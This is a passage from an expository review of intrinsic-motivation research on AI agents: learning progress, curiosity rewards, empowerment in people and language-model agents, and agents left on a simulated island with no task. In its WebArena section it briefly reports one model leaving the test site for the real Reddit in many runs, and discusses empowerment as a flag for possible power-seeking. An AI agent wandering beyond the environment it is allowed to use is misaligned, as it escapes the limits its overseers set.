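OMNI measures learning progress by regularly testing its agent on every task in the pool. That is practical for a thousand or so tasks, but not for the millions that language can describe. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to predict the results of such tests. The model estimates how likely the agent is to succeed at each goal, and the system uses simple arithmetic on these estimates to choose what the agent practises, without prompting the model to say which tasks are interesting.

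### Predicting progress instead of testing for it

The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. It reads a goal and a description of the scene, then picks an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model, with a reward of 1 if the agent achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

Older ways of estimating learning progress have drawbacks when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once after every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes for each practice episode. Recording only the results of practice requires no test episodes, but then a goal's record doesn't change when practice on another goal makes the first one easier. Designers can pool the records of similar goals, but they have to group the goals in advance.

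MAGELLAN's estimator is a second version of the same language model with a small network attached. The language model turns the text of a goal g into a list of numbers, which the small network uses to estimate the probability of success, C(g). MAGELLAN trains both on the outcomes of the agent's 5,000 most recent episodes, weighting the latest more heavily. Similar goals tend to get similar lists, so a success at growing carrots can also raise the estimate for growing tomatoes.

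The software also saves the last 100 versions of the estimator and compares the newest with the oldest:

LP(g) = |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|

Like OMNI's measure, this one counts forgetting as well as improvement, but it also covers goals the agent has never tried. The agent practises goals in proportion to their estimated learning progress, apart from a share the software picks uniformly at random, which falls from 100% to 20%.

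Suppose the estimate has risen from 0.10 to 0.35 for growing a lion in a particular scene and from 0.97 to 0.98 for grasping a desk, and has stayed at 0.01 for an impossible goal. Learning progress is 0.25, 0.01 and zero, respectively. Apart from random picks, the agent practises growing the lion 25 times as often as grasping the desk and never attempts the impossible goal.

### A zoo of mostly impossible goals

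Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text. Each scene contains four objects. The agent can grow a seed by watering it, a baby herbivore by giving it a grown plant, and a baby carnivore by giving it a grown herbivore. Each goal pairs an instruction with a scene, which makes nearly 20 million goals. Most are impossible, and the reason isn't always obvious. For example, if a scene has a lion cub, a calf and a carrot seed but no water, the agent can't grow the lion cub.

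The main experiment used a sample of 25,000 goals. The last column of the table shows how far MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were from the real ones, on average over training, for goals outside this sample.

| Type of goal | Share of goals | Fewest actions needed | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 | 0.05 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 | 0.08 |
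| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 | 0.30 |
| Impossible | 80% | – | – |

An agent choosing goals at random would try to grow a carnivore about once in a thousand episodes. After 500,000 episodes, agents using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time on all four types of possible goal, averaged over eight runs. Agents that chose goals at random or kept separate records for each goal did not reach 90% on all four types.

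Agents that used hand-made groups of goals learned faster still, but they had a large advantage. Gaven and colleagues had put all the impossible goals in a single group out of five, and these agents picked a group at random rather than a goal, so only a fifth of their random picks were impossible goals, compared with four-fifths for MAGELLAN. MAGELLAN still predicted success on unseen goals almost as accurately, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 0.09 for the hand-made groups.

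In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced every goal with a new one partway through training. When the agent had been making progress on carnivore goals, MAGELLAN predicted progress on the new carnivore goals too, and the agent kept improving about as well as it did with hand-made goal groups. The hand-made groups led to new progress sooner when the agent had not been progressing on any goals before the change, because MAGELLAN then had no progress to generalise from.

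### What the model's grasp of meaning contributes

The language model's existing knowledge, such as that lions are carnivores and that seeds need water, seems not to have been enough to predict which goals the agent could achieve. In the run that Gaven and colleagues examined most closely, the model's numerical representations of the goals showed no visible grouping before training, and the estimator gave every goal a success probability of around 0.5. By the end of training, goals of the same type had clustered together, and many impossible goals had also clustered by which object was missing.

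When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network, the agents got no further than growing plants. The model therefore had to learn which goals were alike from the agent's own successes and failures. This training could also help with synonyms, which caused a problem in OMNI, where GPT-3 classed "gather wood" as not worth learning as soon as the agent could "collect wood". MAGELLAN's estimator might make the same mistake at first, but if the agent then failed to gather wood, training would correct the estimate.

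It is still unclear how much the estimator benefits from having been trained on ordinary text. Gaven and colleagues did not compare it with a network that had never learned a language, nor did they replace the animals' names with arbitrary labels. Either test would show whether the meanings of the words matter or only the patterns in which they appear.

The estimator uses the meaning of goals to predict which ones are alike, but it doesn't assess which are worth achieving. An agent using it could still waste time on trivial tasks, such as OMNI's endless arrangements of silverware, though probably less than an agent that tracks each task separately. Once the agent can reliably make many arrangements, the estimator should predict success at the next one too, leaving no progress to pursue. The agent would still pursue a trivial task that takes real practice.

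*Is this machine playing?* (2026) contrasts language-model agents such as Voyager with methods in which an engineered signal, such as learning progress, defines development. MAGELLAN belongs to both groups because its agent is a language model and its drive is a measured quantity.

### Why surprise rewards noise

MAGELLAN measures learning progress by success at tasks. A designer might instead want to reward an agent for information gain, meaning what it learns about how the world works. A language model seems well suited to measuring this. It is a sequence model, a program that predicts what comes next in a sequence, and such models often predict better as the sequence gets longer, even though their weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

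*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) investigates whether a sequence model's predictions can provide a reward equal to information gain. Each episode has a hidden rule θ, drawn at random and then fixed. The agent acts, observes the result and builds up a history h. The sequence model has already been trained on many other episodes and no longer changes, while a separate policy learns to choose actions that earn the reward. For the theory, Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the model makes the best possible predictions from the history.

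The simplest reward is surprise. With ρ(s | h) for the probability that the model gives to the next observation s, it is

r = −log ρ(s | h)

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that its average is

E[r] = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

The first term is the information gain. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the rule.

Suppose an agent can look into either of two boxes. One contains a card that is equally likely to be red or black and stays the same all episode. The other shows the result of a new coin toss at every look. The first look at the card gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information, and later looks give neither. Every toss gives one bit of surprise but no information about the rule that generates the tosses. Over ten looks, the coin gives ten bits of surprise and the card only one, so an agent that seeks surprise will keep watching the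 coin. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching television static.

In a world without noise, the second term is zero and surprise equals the information gain. Surprise can then work well in practice, as *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) found in a text world much like Little-Zoo. A fixed language model predicted what would happen next, using written hypotheses about the world in its prompt. A separate policy collected observations, and another language model used them to revise the hypotheses.

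Levy and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than having no hypotheses. When the policy was rewarded for surprise, its average score over the run for predicting plant growth was 0.62. When it was rewarded for learning progress on single events, the score was −0.07. The estimates of learning progress were noisy, and the agent spent most of its time just moving from object to object.

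The surprise reward also benefited from a coincidence in this environment. More complicated events had longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the reward led the agent towards the most complicated events. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to happen in more complex environments.

### An impossibility theorem and an exception

An obvious way to avoid rewarding noise is to check whether an observation improves later predictions. Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that does this by hiding the observation s from the model and measuring how much worse it predicts the rest of the episode:

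r = Σ [log ρ(s′ | h′) − log ρ(s′ | h′ without s)]

Here s′ is each later observation and h′ is the history up to that point. A coin toss earns no reward, because knowing its result doesn't help the model predict later tosses.

But an observation can improve later predictions without revealing anything about the rule. Suppose gusts of wind push the agent around at random. Observing where the agent has landed improves the model's prediction of its position one step later, even if the model already captures exactly how the wind behaves. The reward counts this improvement as progress, and a longer episode doesn't remove the error.

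Elmoznino and colleagues proved a limit on rewards calculated from a finite number of the model's probabilities for observations, given any parts of the episode. For each such reward, there is at least one environment in which its average differs from the information gain. The proof constructs two environments in which the reward has the same average but the information gain is different, so the reward must be wrong in at least one of them.

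The theorem shows that no single reward is exactly right in every noisy environment where each state affects the next. A given reward may still be exact in some of these environments, and an inexact reward may still be useful. The theorem doesn't cover deterministic environments, where plain surprise is already exact.

The positive result applies when an outcome depends on the agent's action and the hidden rule but not on the previous state. Chemical tests on fresh samples meet this condition because one test doesn't affect the next. Under this condition, the error in the wind example disappears. The average reward never exceeds the information gain and approaches it as the episode gets longer. In a short episode, the average reward can be too low because later observations may reveal the same fact, so hiding one of them makes little difference.

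Schmidhuber's original form of learning progress is also usable in this setting. It measures how much better a model would predict an observation after learning from it. A sequence model's predictions don't generally provide this measure, but when the previous state doesn't matter, the software can have the model predict the result of repeating the same action. On average, this reward is at least as large as the information gain, so the two rewards bracket the true value.

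Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards on Mastermind, a game in which the player has to work out a secret code of coloured pegs. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs have the right colour and how many of those are also in the right position. The researchers trained a policy on each reward, then measured how much probability the sequence model assigned to the true code after the policy's guesses. In the ordinary, noise-free game, training on any of the rewards worked about as well as training directly on this measure.

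The researchers then added a trick colour, which changed from episode to episode and never appeared in the code. If a guess included it, the software replaced the pegs of that colour with random colours before giving feedback. This made the feedback less predictable and less informative. The policy trained on surprise now did worse than random guessing, while the policies trained on the other two rewards still did well.

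### What the theorem means for Voyager

The theorem limits rewards built from the probabilities that a model gives to observations. Voyager has no such reward, because its software never measures how well GPT-4 predicted what happened. We therefore need experiments, rather than the theorem, to determine whether GPT-4's proposals are a good guide to informative experience.

The theorem would matter if someone added a curiosity reward based on GPT-4's predictions. The positive result wouldn't cover ordinary Minecraft play, where an action's outcome depends on the agent's position and inventory. It might cover recipe tests like ADAM's, because ADAM can start each test with any items it has already discovered. The agent then chooses the items as part of its action, and earlier events matter much less.

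Even there, the guarantee depends on nearly perfect predictions. Elmoznino and colleagues used sequence models trained specifically for each game, and they warn that the probabilities of large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated. They suggest that one might get around the theorem by reading the hidden rule from the model's internal activity instead of relying on its predictions.

### Combining a formula with a model's judgement

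Other systems put a formula and a model's judgement into the same reward. In Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, the judgement comes from GPT-4, which compares pairs of images from an environment and picks the more interesting one. A smaller network learns from these choices to score any image. The formula is a stand-in for information gain: several networks predict what will happen next, and the agent earns reward where they disagree. The total reward is

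r = interestingness + β × disagreement

The software increases β once the agent reaches a state that scores as interesting, so the agent tends to go somewhere interesting first and then experiment there.

Sancaktar and colleagues found that each part had a weakness when used alone. With only the formula, a simulated robot arm at a desk spent most of its time stretching, whereas the full system interacted more with most of the objects. With only the judgement, an agent in a dungeon game often took a key to a locked chest and then stayed beside it, because being there with the key counted as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode. OMNI avoids this problem because it uses the model's judgement only as a filter.

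*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula like METRA's to reward skills for moving far apart, but measures distance with a language model. GPT-4 Turbo describes each state in words, and the distance between two states is the difference between the embeddings of their descriptions. In one test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. The skills moved the cube half a metre on average, five times as far as those of the next best method, while DIAYN and DADS could not move it at all.

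Much of that success may come from the prompt, which told the model to describe only the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then only how far the cube had moved. The researchers had decided that moving the cube was what mattered, and they gave the other methods no equivalent hint. Choosing the inputs to DIAYN's discriminator has a similar effect, but a prompt is easier to write and can change the focus partway through an episode.

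A foundation model can also be used to withhold reward for unwanted behaviour. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) multiplies METRA's reward by a score that is 1 for desirable states and 0 for undesirable ones. People describe what they want, such as a robot that doesn't flip over, and a model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring rule. When the half-cheetah robot learned from images, a model that matches pictures to text provided the score instead. The robot flipped over in more than 70% of episodes with METRA alone but rarely did with the combined method, which covered about as much ground. An agent trained on the score alone learned mostly to stay still. Because the score only multiplies METRA's reward, it can remove reward but not add any, so the drive to move still comes from METRA's formula.

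In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) reverse these roles. They have a language model propose new concepts for the agent's planning, such as a fact to track or an action with certain effects, and use a formula to choose which to keep. The software tests each concept on a sample of goals that the agent cannot yet achieve. It keeps the concept if the improvement in success, weighted by how likely the concept is to be valid, exceeds a penalty for enlarging the library of concepts.

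This score approximates what Dai and colleagues call representational empowerment, which applies the empowerment formula to an agent's changes to its own model of the world instead of its actions in the world. Libraries built with the score were smaller than those of rival methods and transferred better to new tasks. Both advantages disappeared when the researchers removed the score.

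## Measuring empowerment in the behaviour of people and language-model agents

Designers use empowerment to train agents, but researchers can also calculate it for people and for agents trained in other ways. If a child or a language model keeps choosing whatever gives the most control over what happens next, an information-theoretic drive might describe the behaviour even though nobody designed it in. Language-model agents would then be more similar to agents built with such drives than their designs suggest. Researchers have looked for this pattern in two games and in ordinary tasks on websites.

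### How people play Little Alchemy 2

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game that starts with four elements: water, fire, earth and air. The player combines two at a time. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce another element, which the player keeps and can use again. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and clay and life make a human. The game has 720 elements in all, and players get no reward for finding one beyond the element itself.

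*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people prefer elements with many further uses, based on about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. In the game, the element "human" can be combined with others to make 83 new elements, whereas "alien" leads only to a UFO. In the paper, an element's empowerment is the number of new elements it can help make.

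Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers had to estimate what a player might expect. They trained two neural networks on part of the game's recipes, using embeddings of the elements' names learned from Wikipedia. One network predicted whether a pair would work and the other predicted what it would make. The value of combining A and B is

E(A, B) = P(success) × Σ P(result i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the number of new elements that i can lead to. Suppose there is an 80% chance that clay and life will work, and that they can only make a human. The pair is then worth 0.8 × 83, or about 66. If space and life have the same chance of making an alien, that pair is worth 0.8.

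This is a learned estimate of future usefulness, and it differs from empowerment in the sense of channel capacity, which depends on what the player can bring about from the current state. Since nothing in the game is random, the capacity for one attempt is the logarithm of the number of different collections the player could have afterwards. The 83 uses of a human include combinations with elements that the player may not find for hours, if ever.

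The main rival explanation was that people try elements they have seldom used. Brändle and colleagues scored this as

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has chosen the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one that the player has chosen nine times scores 0.68.

The researchers paired each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen instead, and fitted a statistical model to tell them apart. The best model gave a weight of 0.38 to empowerment and 0.22 to uncertainty. People were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with many uses, though success by itself was associated with a lower chance of continuing. This is the study's most interesting evidence for a drive, because the players were unpaid and could stop whenever they liked.

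Players may appear to value empowerment simply because they choose pairs they expect to work, since a failed pair makes nothing. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared each choice with a random pair that had the same result, success or failure. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's true recipes, still helped to predict the choices, but its weight was only 0.08. Expected success probably explains much, but not all, of the original pattern.

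Next they built two smaller games with identical recipes. Tiny Alchemy kept the elements' names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels scrambled the pictures and gave the elements nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Flut". Participants in both games earned money for finding new elements.

| Game | Participants | Average attempts | Average elements found | Weight on empowerment | Weight on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
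| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | 466 | 89 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | 159 | 28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Each element had the same uses in both games, but people preferred useful elements only in the game that kept the elements' meanings. They had evidently relied on what they knew about the world to guess which elements would be useful.

This complicates the earlier idea of renaming objects to tell drives apart. People also behaved differently when the names changed, but they may have wanted useful elements as much as before and been unable to recognise them. A renaming test is therefore informative only if the agent has time to relearn what each object can do.

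### Language models in the same game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had language models play Little Alchemy 2 for 500 attempts. At each attempt, a model received the rules, its current elements and the game's history, and chose two elements to combine. The researchers compared the results with Brändle and colleagues' data on people.

| Player | Average elements found |
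|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The exception, o1, is an OpenAI model from December 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model of that period, came close to the human average.

That human average makes the models look better by comparison, because it depends on patience as well as skill. 90% of the people stopped before 500 attempts, and the typical player made far fewer. The paid players of Tiny Alchemy, who made 466 attempts on average, found 89 elements even though that game has fewer to find. GPT-4o may therefore have been further behind a persistent person than the table indicates, but o1's lead is so large that it would probably remain in a fairer comparison.

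Pan and colleagues then estimated how much each player's choices depended on empowerment and uncertainty. Most of the models gave empowerment a weight near zero, well below people's, but o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the other models try less-used elements more often but did not clearly change the weight they gave empowerment. When given advice on strategy and instructions to reason and reflect, GPT-4o produced an average of 43 elements, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

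o1's behaviour is not enough to show that it has a drive for empowerment, because the models may have learned recipes from text about the game. The game came out in 2017, and people have downloaded it more than ten million times. A model that has learned the recipe for a human can make one early without favouring useful elements.

The method may also exaggerate the preference. Pan and colleagues' main analysis accounted for uncertainty and the number of attempts, but did not include Brändle and colleagues' controls for expected success. Pan and colleagues also raised an element's empowerment score whenever it helped to make something new, and lowered it slightly after a failure, so a player that kept using ingredients that had worked before would appear to value empowerment. The task was to discover elements, so o1 had reason to choose useful ones even if it did not value empowerment itself.

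One published piece of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning illustrates the difficulty. At attempt 200, when it had 48 elements, the model listed earlier failures and chose to combine city and water because the pair was untried and might make a port or harbour, but the attempt failed. The reasoning addressed whether the pair would work and did not mention what a harbour could lead to.

Pan and colleagues also examined the larger Llama model with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler units. The model processes text in a series of layers. The unit that correlated most strongly with an element's uncertainty was in layer 2 (0.73), and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The unit that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model makes its choice before it has computed how useful an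 element is, so they describe it as thinking too fast.

Switching off the empowerment unit reduced the already small weight the model gave empowerment, so the unit seems to affect the model's choices. But strengthening the unit did not help the model play better. The unit could instead represent something simpler, such as how common a word is, since people write about humans much more than about aliens.

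Pan and colleagues' NeurIPS version, published later in 2025, keeps the main findings and adds a comparison of reasoning styles, in which GPT-4o reasoned briefly while the DeepSeek model repeatedly reviewed past attempts. A newer study, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), uses a different alchemy game, in which players learn hidden recipes for potions and can use some finished potions as ingredients. Recipe guides for Little Alchemy 2 would not help in this game, and the models' choices of what to learn still differed from people's.

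### Adults, children and trained agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculated empowerment as an actual channel capacity in Crafter, the simplified Minecraft that OMNI's agents also played. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, none of whom had seen the game before, play for up to 20 minutes. The researchers explained the controls but set no goal and showed no score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average, and children more than 1,300.

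They compared these players with four groups of 13 artificial agents. APT agents earned reward for entropy, meaning they visited a wide variety of states. NovelD agents earned reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, a stand-in for information gain. A third group earned reward for achievements such as making a pickaxe, and a fourth acted at random. No group was trained on empowerment, because calculating it at that scale would have required too much computation.

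Lidayan and colleagues reduced each moment of play to a state consisting of what the player was facing, the contents of the inventory, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They ignored movement and calculated three quantities from the remaining data.

Entropy was calculated with the usual formula from how often the player was in each state. For information gain, an action that the player had tried N times in a given state contributed log(1 + N) in total. The first try adds 0.69 nats, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10, and the final measure is the average gain per action. Unfamiliar actions score highly even if they have no effect, so this is a cruder measure than the change in an agent's beliefs.

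To measure empowerment, the researchers counted how often each action had led to each outcome in a state, used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute the channel capacity from those counts, and added up the results for all states. Suppose a player facing a crafting table has tried every action and found that one makes a pickaxe, one makes a sword and the rest do nothing. That state has three distinguishable outcomes, so it contributes log 3, or about 1.1 nats. The calculation treats the outcomes of untried actions as completely unpredictable, so a player who never uses the table gains no empowerment from it, and the total measures only the control that a player has experienced.

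Adults scored higher than the APT and NovelD agents on every measure of exploration, although each agent took a million steps, several hundred times as many as a typical adult. Adults also scored higher than all the trained agents on entropy, information gain and empowerment. NovelD agents explored about as well as children, except that they covered less of the map.

Adults with more achievements also had significantly higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, only entropy and empowerment were significantly higher in those with more achievements. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Lidayan and colleagues had found no such link with information gain for adults either, so the adult result for information gain is less secure. They suggest that children try as many things as adults but are worse at guessing which will work. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* raises the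 similar possibility that differences between children and adults in Little Alchemy reflect how much of the world they have experienced.

These correlations are weak evidence of what people were pursuing. Players often gain a new item when they unlock an achievement, which creates new states, and both entropy and total empowerment tend to rise as a player reaches more states. Someone who cared only about getting a diamond would still collect wood, stone and iron on the way, and so would score well on both entropy and empowerment.

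The trained agents show more directly that an agent's score on a measure may not reflect what it aims for. APT agents were rewarded for entropy but ended up with less of it than the NovelD agents or the agents trained on achievements. Lidayan and colleagues think this is because the APT agents pursued variety in their detailed observations, including meaningless variety, while the researchers measured variety in simplified states. The agents trained on achievements were not rewarded for having control, yet NovelD agents surpassed them only on information gain.

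Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy might be a better guide early in exploration, and empowerment later, once a player has seen most of the states but is still learning to control them. They did not train agents this way in their experiment, so the idea remains a suggestion for designers.

The researchers also recorded what some participants said to themselves and used GPT-3.5 to pick out goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff", and questions. Goals made up 21% of children's remarks and 10% of adults'. Children who voiced goals more often earned more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80, while asking questions made no clear difference.

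This finding is preliminary. It is based on ten children, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.95, and Lidayan and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several relationships. Children who are keen to explore may also simply talk more about their plans. If the finding holds up, children may explore partly by setting themselves goals in words, which is closer to Voyager's written tasks than to maximising any of the three quantities.

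### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Counting outcomes works in Crafter because its states can be reduced to a short description, but it fails for an agent that browses the web, where the same situation can be worded in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) addresses this with EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from the text of an agent's observations and actions.

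EELMA measures a quantity called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the agent's action and a later state, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely. The calculation uses the agent's own choices instead of searching for the ones that would maximise this information, so the result may be much lower than the control the agent really has, as in the earlier example with 100 actions.

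The measure therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as its surroundings. An expert that always made the same move in a given situation would score zero, however good the move was. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals so that their actions would vary.

The method starts by taking an observation, the action that followed and a later observation from each transcript. A language model embeds these texts, so that different descriptions of the same situation come out similar. Two further networks then learn to pick the real later observation out of a batch that includes observations from other transcripts. They do this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. The difference between the two resulting scores approximates

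log [ P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) ]

and the average difference is the estimate. Suppose a certain page follows the current one 10% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after the agent clicks a particular link. If the agent clicks the link and reaches the page, that step contributes log₂ 8, or three bits.

Song and colleagues checked the method on text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical ordering of the states. When they paraphrased the observations, the estimates stayed accurate in the grid world, but one test in the Tower of Hanoi gave an average of 0.025 bits for a true value of 0.295. The method can therefore fail when small differences in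 wording matter.

Song and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge empowerment from a definition and a summary of what had happened in each state. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high, which they take as a warning against relying on a model's verbal judgement. But their prompt asked for a score out of ten, while the true values were fractions of a bit, so we can't tell from this result whether the model would rank the states correctly.

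### Does empowerment predict success?

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a measure of general ability that needs no list of tasks. The idea has some theoretical support, because high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward if rewards are spread evenly over all the states, the agent can reach every state, and it chooses its actions roughly in line with their value. Real users' goals are not spread evenly, so experiments are needed to show whether the measure works in practice.

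In the two simple games, agents with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward. In the Tower of Hanoi, removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.29 to 0.09 bits and lowered performance. The model was the same in both cases, so the drop in empowerment seems to reflect a reduced ability to plan.

Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four kinds of site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. On shopping tasks there was no clear relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than reaching the right page. When they pooled all four kinds of site, the correlation was 0.39, still better than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

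Reward in these comparisons was worth less the longer an agent took, which matters for the result. The table shows three of the models on tasks from a copy of Reddit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, discounted for time | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment. It earned less reward than GPT-4o because it took longer, but it still earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Effective empowerment may therefore depend more on how directly an agent gets to places than on whether it eventually does what the user wants.

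A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the test site in about 40% of its Reddit runs, mostly for the real Reddit. This gave it a wide range of destinations and a fairly high empowerment estimate but did not help with its tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, larger Qwen models had higher empowerment and earned more reward in the airline tasks. In the retail tasks, where every model almost always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

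In another experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a separate page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and entering invalid ones scored −0.094. The negative figure reflects estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative, but the difference between the two scores was clear.

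The method identified the moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site, although nobody had labelled that moment as important. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to flag actions that deserve a closer look. They also point out that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. GPT-4o could complete its task only by logging in, which is enough to explain why it did.

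### Having, tracking and seeking empowerment

An agent has empowerment if its actions can bring about many different outcomes. It tracks empowerment if something inside it varies with how much control different situations offer. It seeks empowerment if it chooses situations because they offer more control. For example, a caretaker with a master key has access to every room, even if he thinks the key is an ordinary one. If he learns what it opens, he tracks the control it gives him. If he picks it from a row of keys because it gives him more control, he seeks that control. His seeking counts as a drive if he has no particular door to open.

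GPT-4o gained empowerment when it logged in, and the Crafter agents trained on achievements gained a lot of it as a by-product. The larger Llama model may track how useful elements are but hardly act on it. People playing Little Alchemy 2 probably seek useful elements to some extent, and o1 behaved as if it did, but useful elements also help players find more elements. The evidence is consistent with an agent having high empowerment, or acting as if it valued empowerment, without being driven by it.

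To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change only how much control a situation offers. Tiny Pixels did the opposite by changing the meanings of the elements and leaving their uses alone.

Suppose an agent can enter either of two rooms with arbitrary names, each with eight buttons and eight coloured lights. In one room, each button turns on a different light. In the other, pressing any button turns on a random light. The agent has no task, and it has practised in both rooms until it knows how they work. Empowerment is three bits in the first room and zero in the second, but both rooms show the same variety of lights, and the agent has little left to learn in either. The experimenter records which room the agent prefers, then secretly swaps the wiring, gives the agent time to discover the change, and lets it choose again.

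If the agent's preference moves to the room where the buttons now work, it was choosing control. If it can predict what the buttons do but shows no such preference, it tracks control without seeking it. If it prefers the same room as before, something else about that room must have attracted it. An agent that follows the working buttons might still be preparing for a task it expects later, so the experimenter should repeat the test after clearly telling the agent that no task will follow. If the preference persisted, it would be much better evidence of a drive than a high empowerment score.

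## Eko: thirty hours in an unfamiliar world with no task

Testing whether an agent has a drive of its own requires giving it no task. Voyager doesn't meet this condition, because GPT-4 is prompted to propose new and interesting tasks. In *Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT let coding assistants control a body on a simulated island with no task, reward or curriculum, and recorded what they did for thirty hours.

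### The island and the instructions

The agent, Eko, consists of an ordinary coding assistant, a simulated body and a folder of files. In the main experiment, the assistant was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026. Thirteen agents started from the same instructions, each alone on its own copy of the island.

The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, and contains twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads a list of the name, position, size and colour of everything on the island, and receives no images. It has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. New cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough, a surprise the designers hid for the agents to discover.

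The opening message was "Begin". Language models tend to finish a piece of work and then wait for the user. Whenever Eko did this, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and returned the island to its original state. Cloos and colleagues cleared the conversation because agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

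The files carry the agent's experience from one hour to the next. One is a diary, which the agent adds to but never rewrites. Another holds general knowledge and techniques, which the agent can revise. A third, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also describes a love of exploring and learning new things.

### What the agents did

The agents built towers, climbed platforms and arranged cubes into letters and pictures. They threw cubes through the ring as if playing basketball and bowled with the rock. Sometimes they did nothing and answered each automatic message with a single full stop.

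Agent 9 tried to reach the top of the Spire in its first hour and failed. An hour later, it discovered that, contrary to one of its notes, it could put the rock down where it wanted. It carried the rock up to the platform below the Spire, climbed on it, jumped and fell short. It then stacked two cubes on the rock and got to the top. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, one of them only in its last hour.

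Agent 10 taught itself to juggle two blocks by throwing them straight up and catching them. It recorded ten perfect cycles, built a monument to celebrate, and then tried fifty. The program reported complete success in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It had been grabbing each block again almost as soon as it let go. It wrote a correction in its diary, lengthened the wait between cycles, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

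*Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes how Agent 2 made a memorial after losing the ring, the rock and a block in the sea around the island. It laid out four blocks in a diamond, walked to each point in turn, and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, drawn from classic accounts of people and animals: making up unnecessary rules, returning to the same activity with variations, engaging in make-believe, and pursuing goals for their own sake without becoming too attached to them. They cite the juggling as an example of the last sign because the agent cancelled its own record and started again under stricter rules. That reading is reasonable, but the behavior could also be ordinary coding competence, since a good coding assistant should notice when a program finishes impossibly fast.

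### What thirty hours taught them

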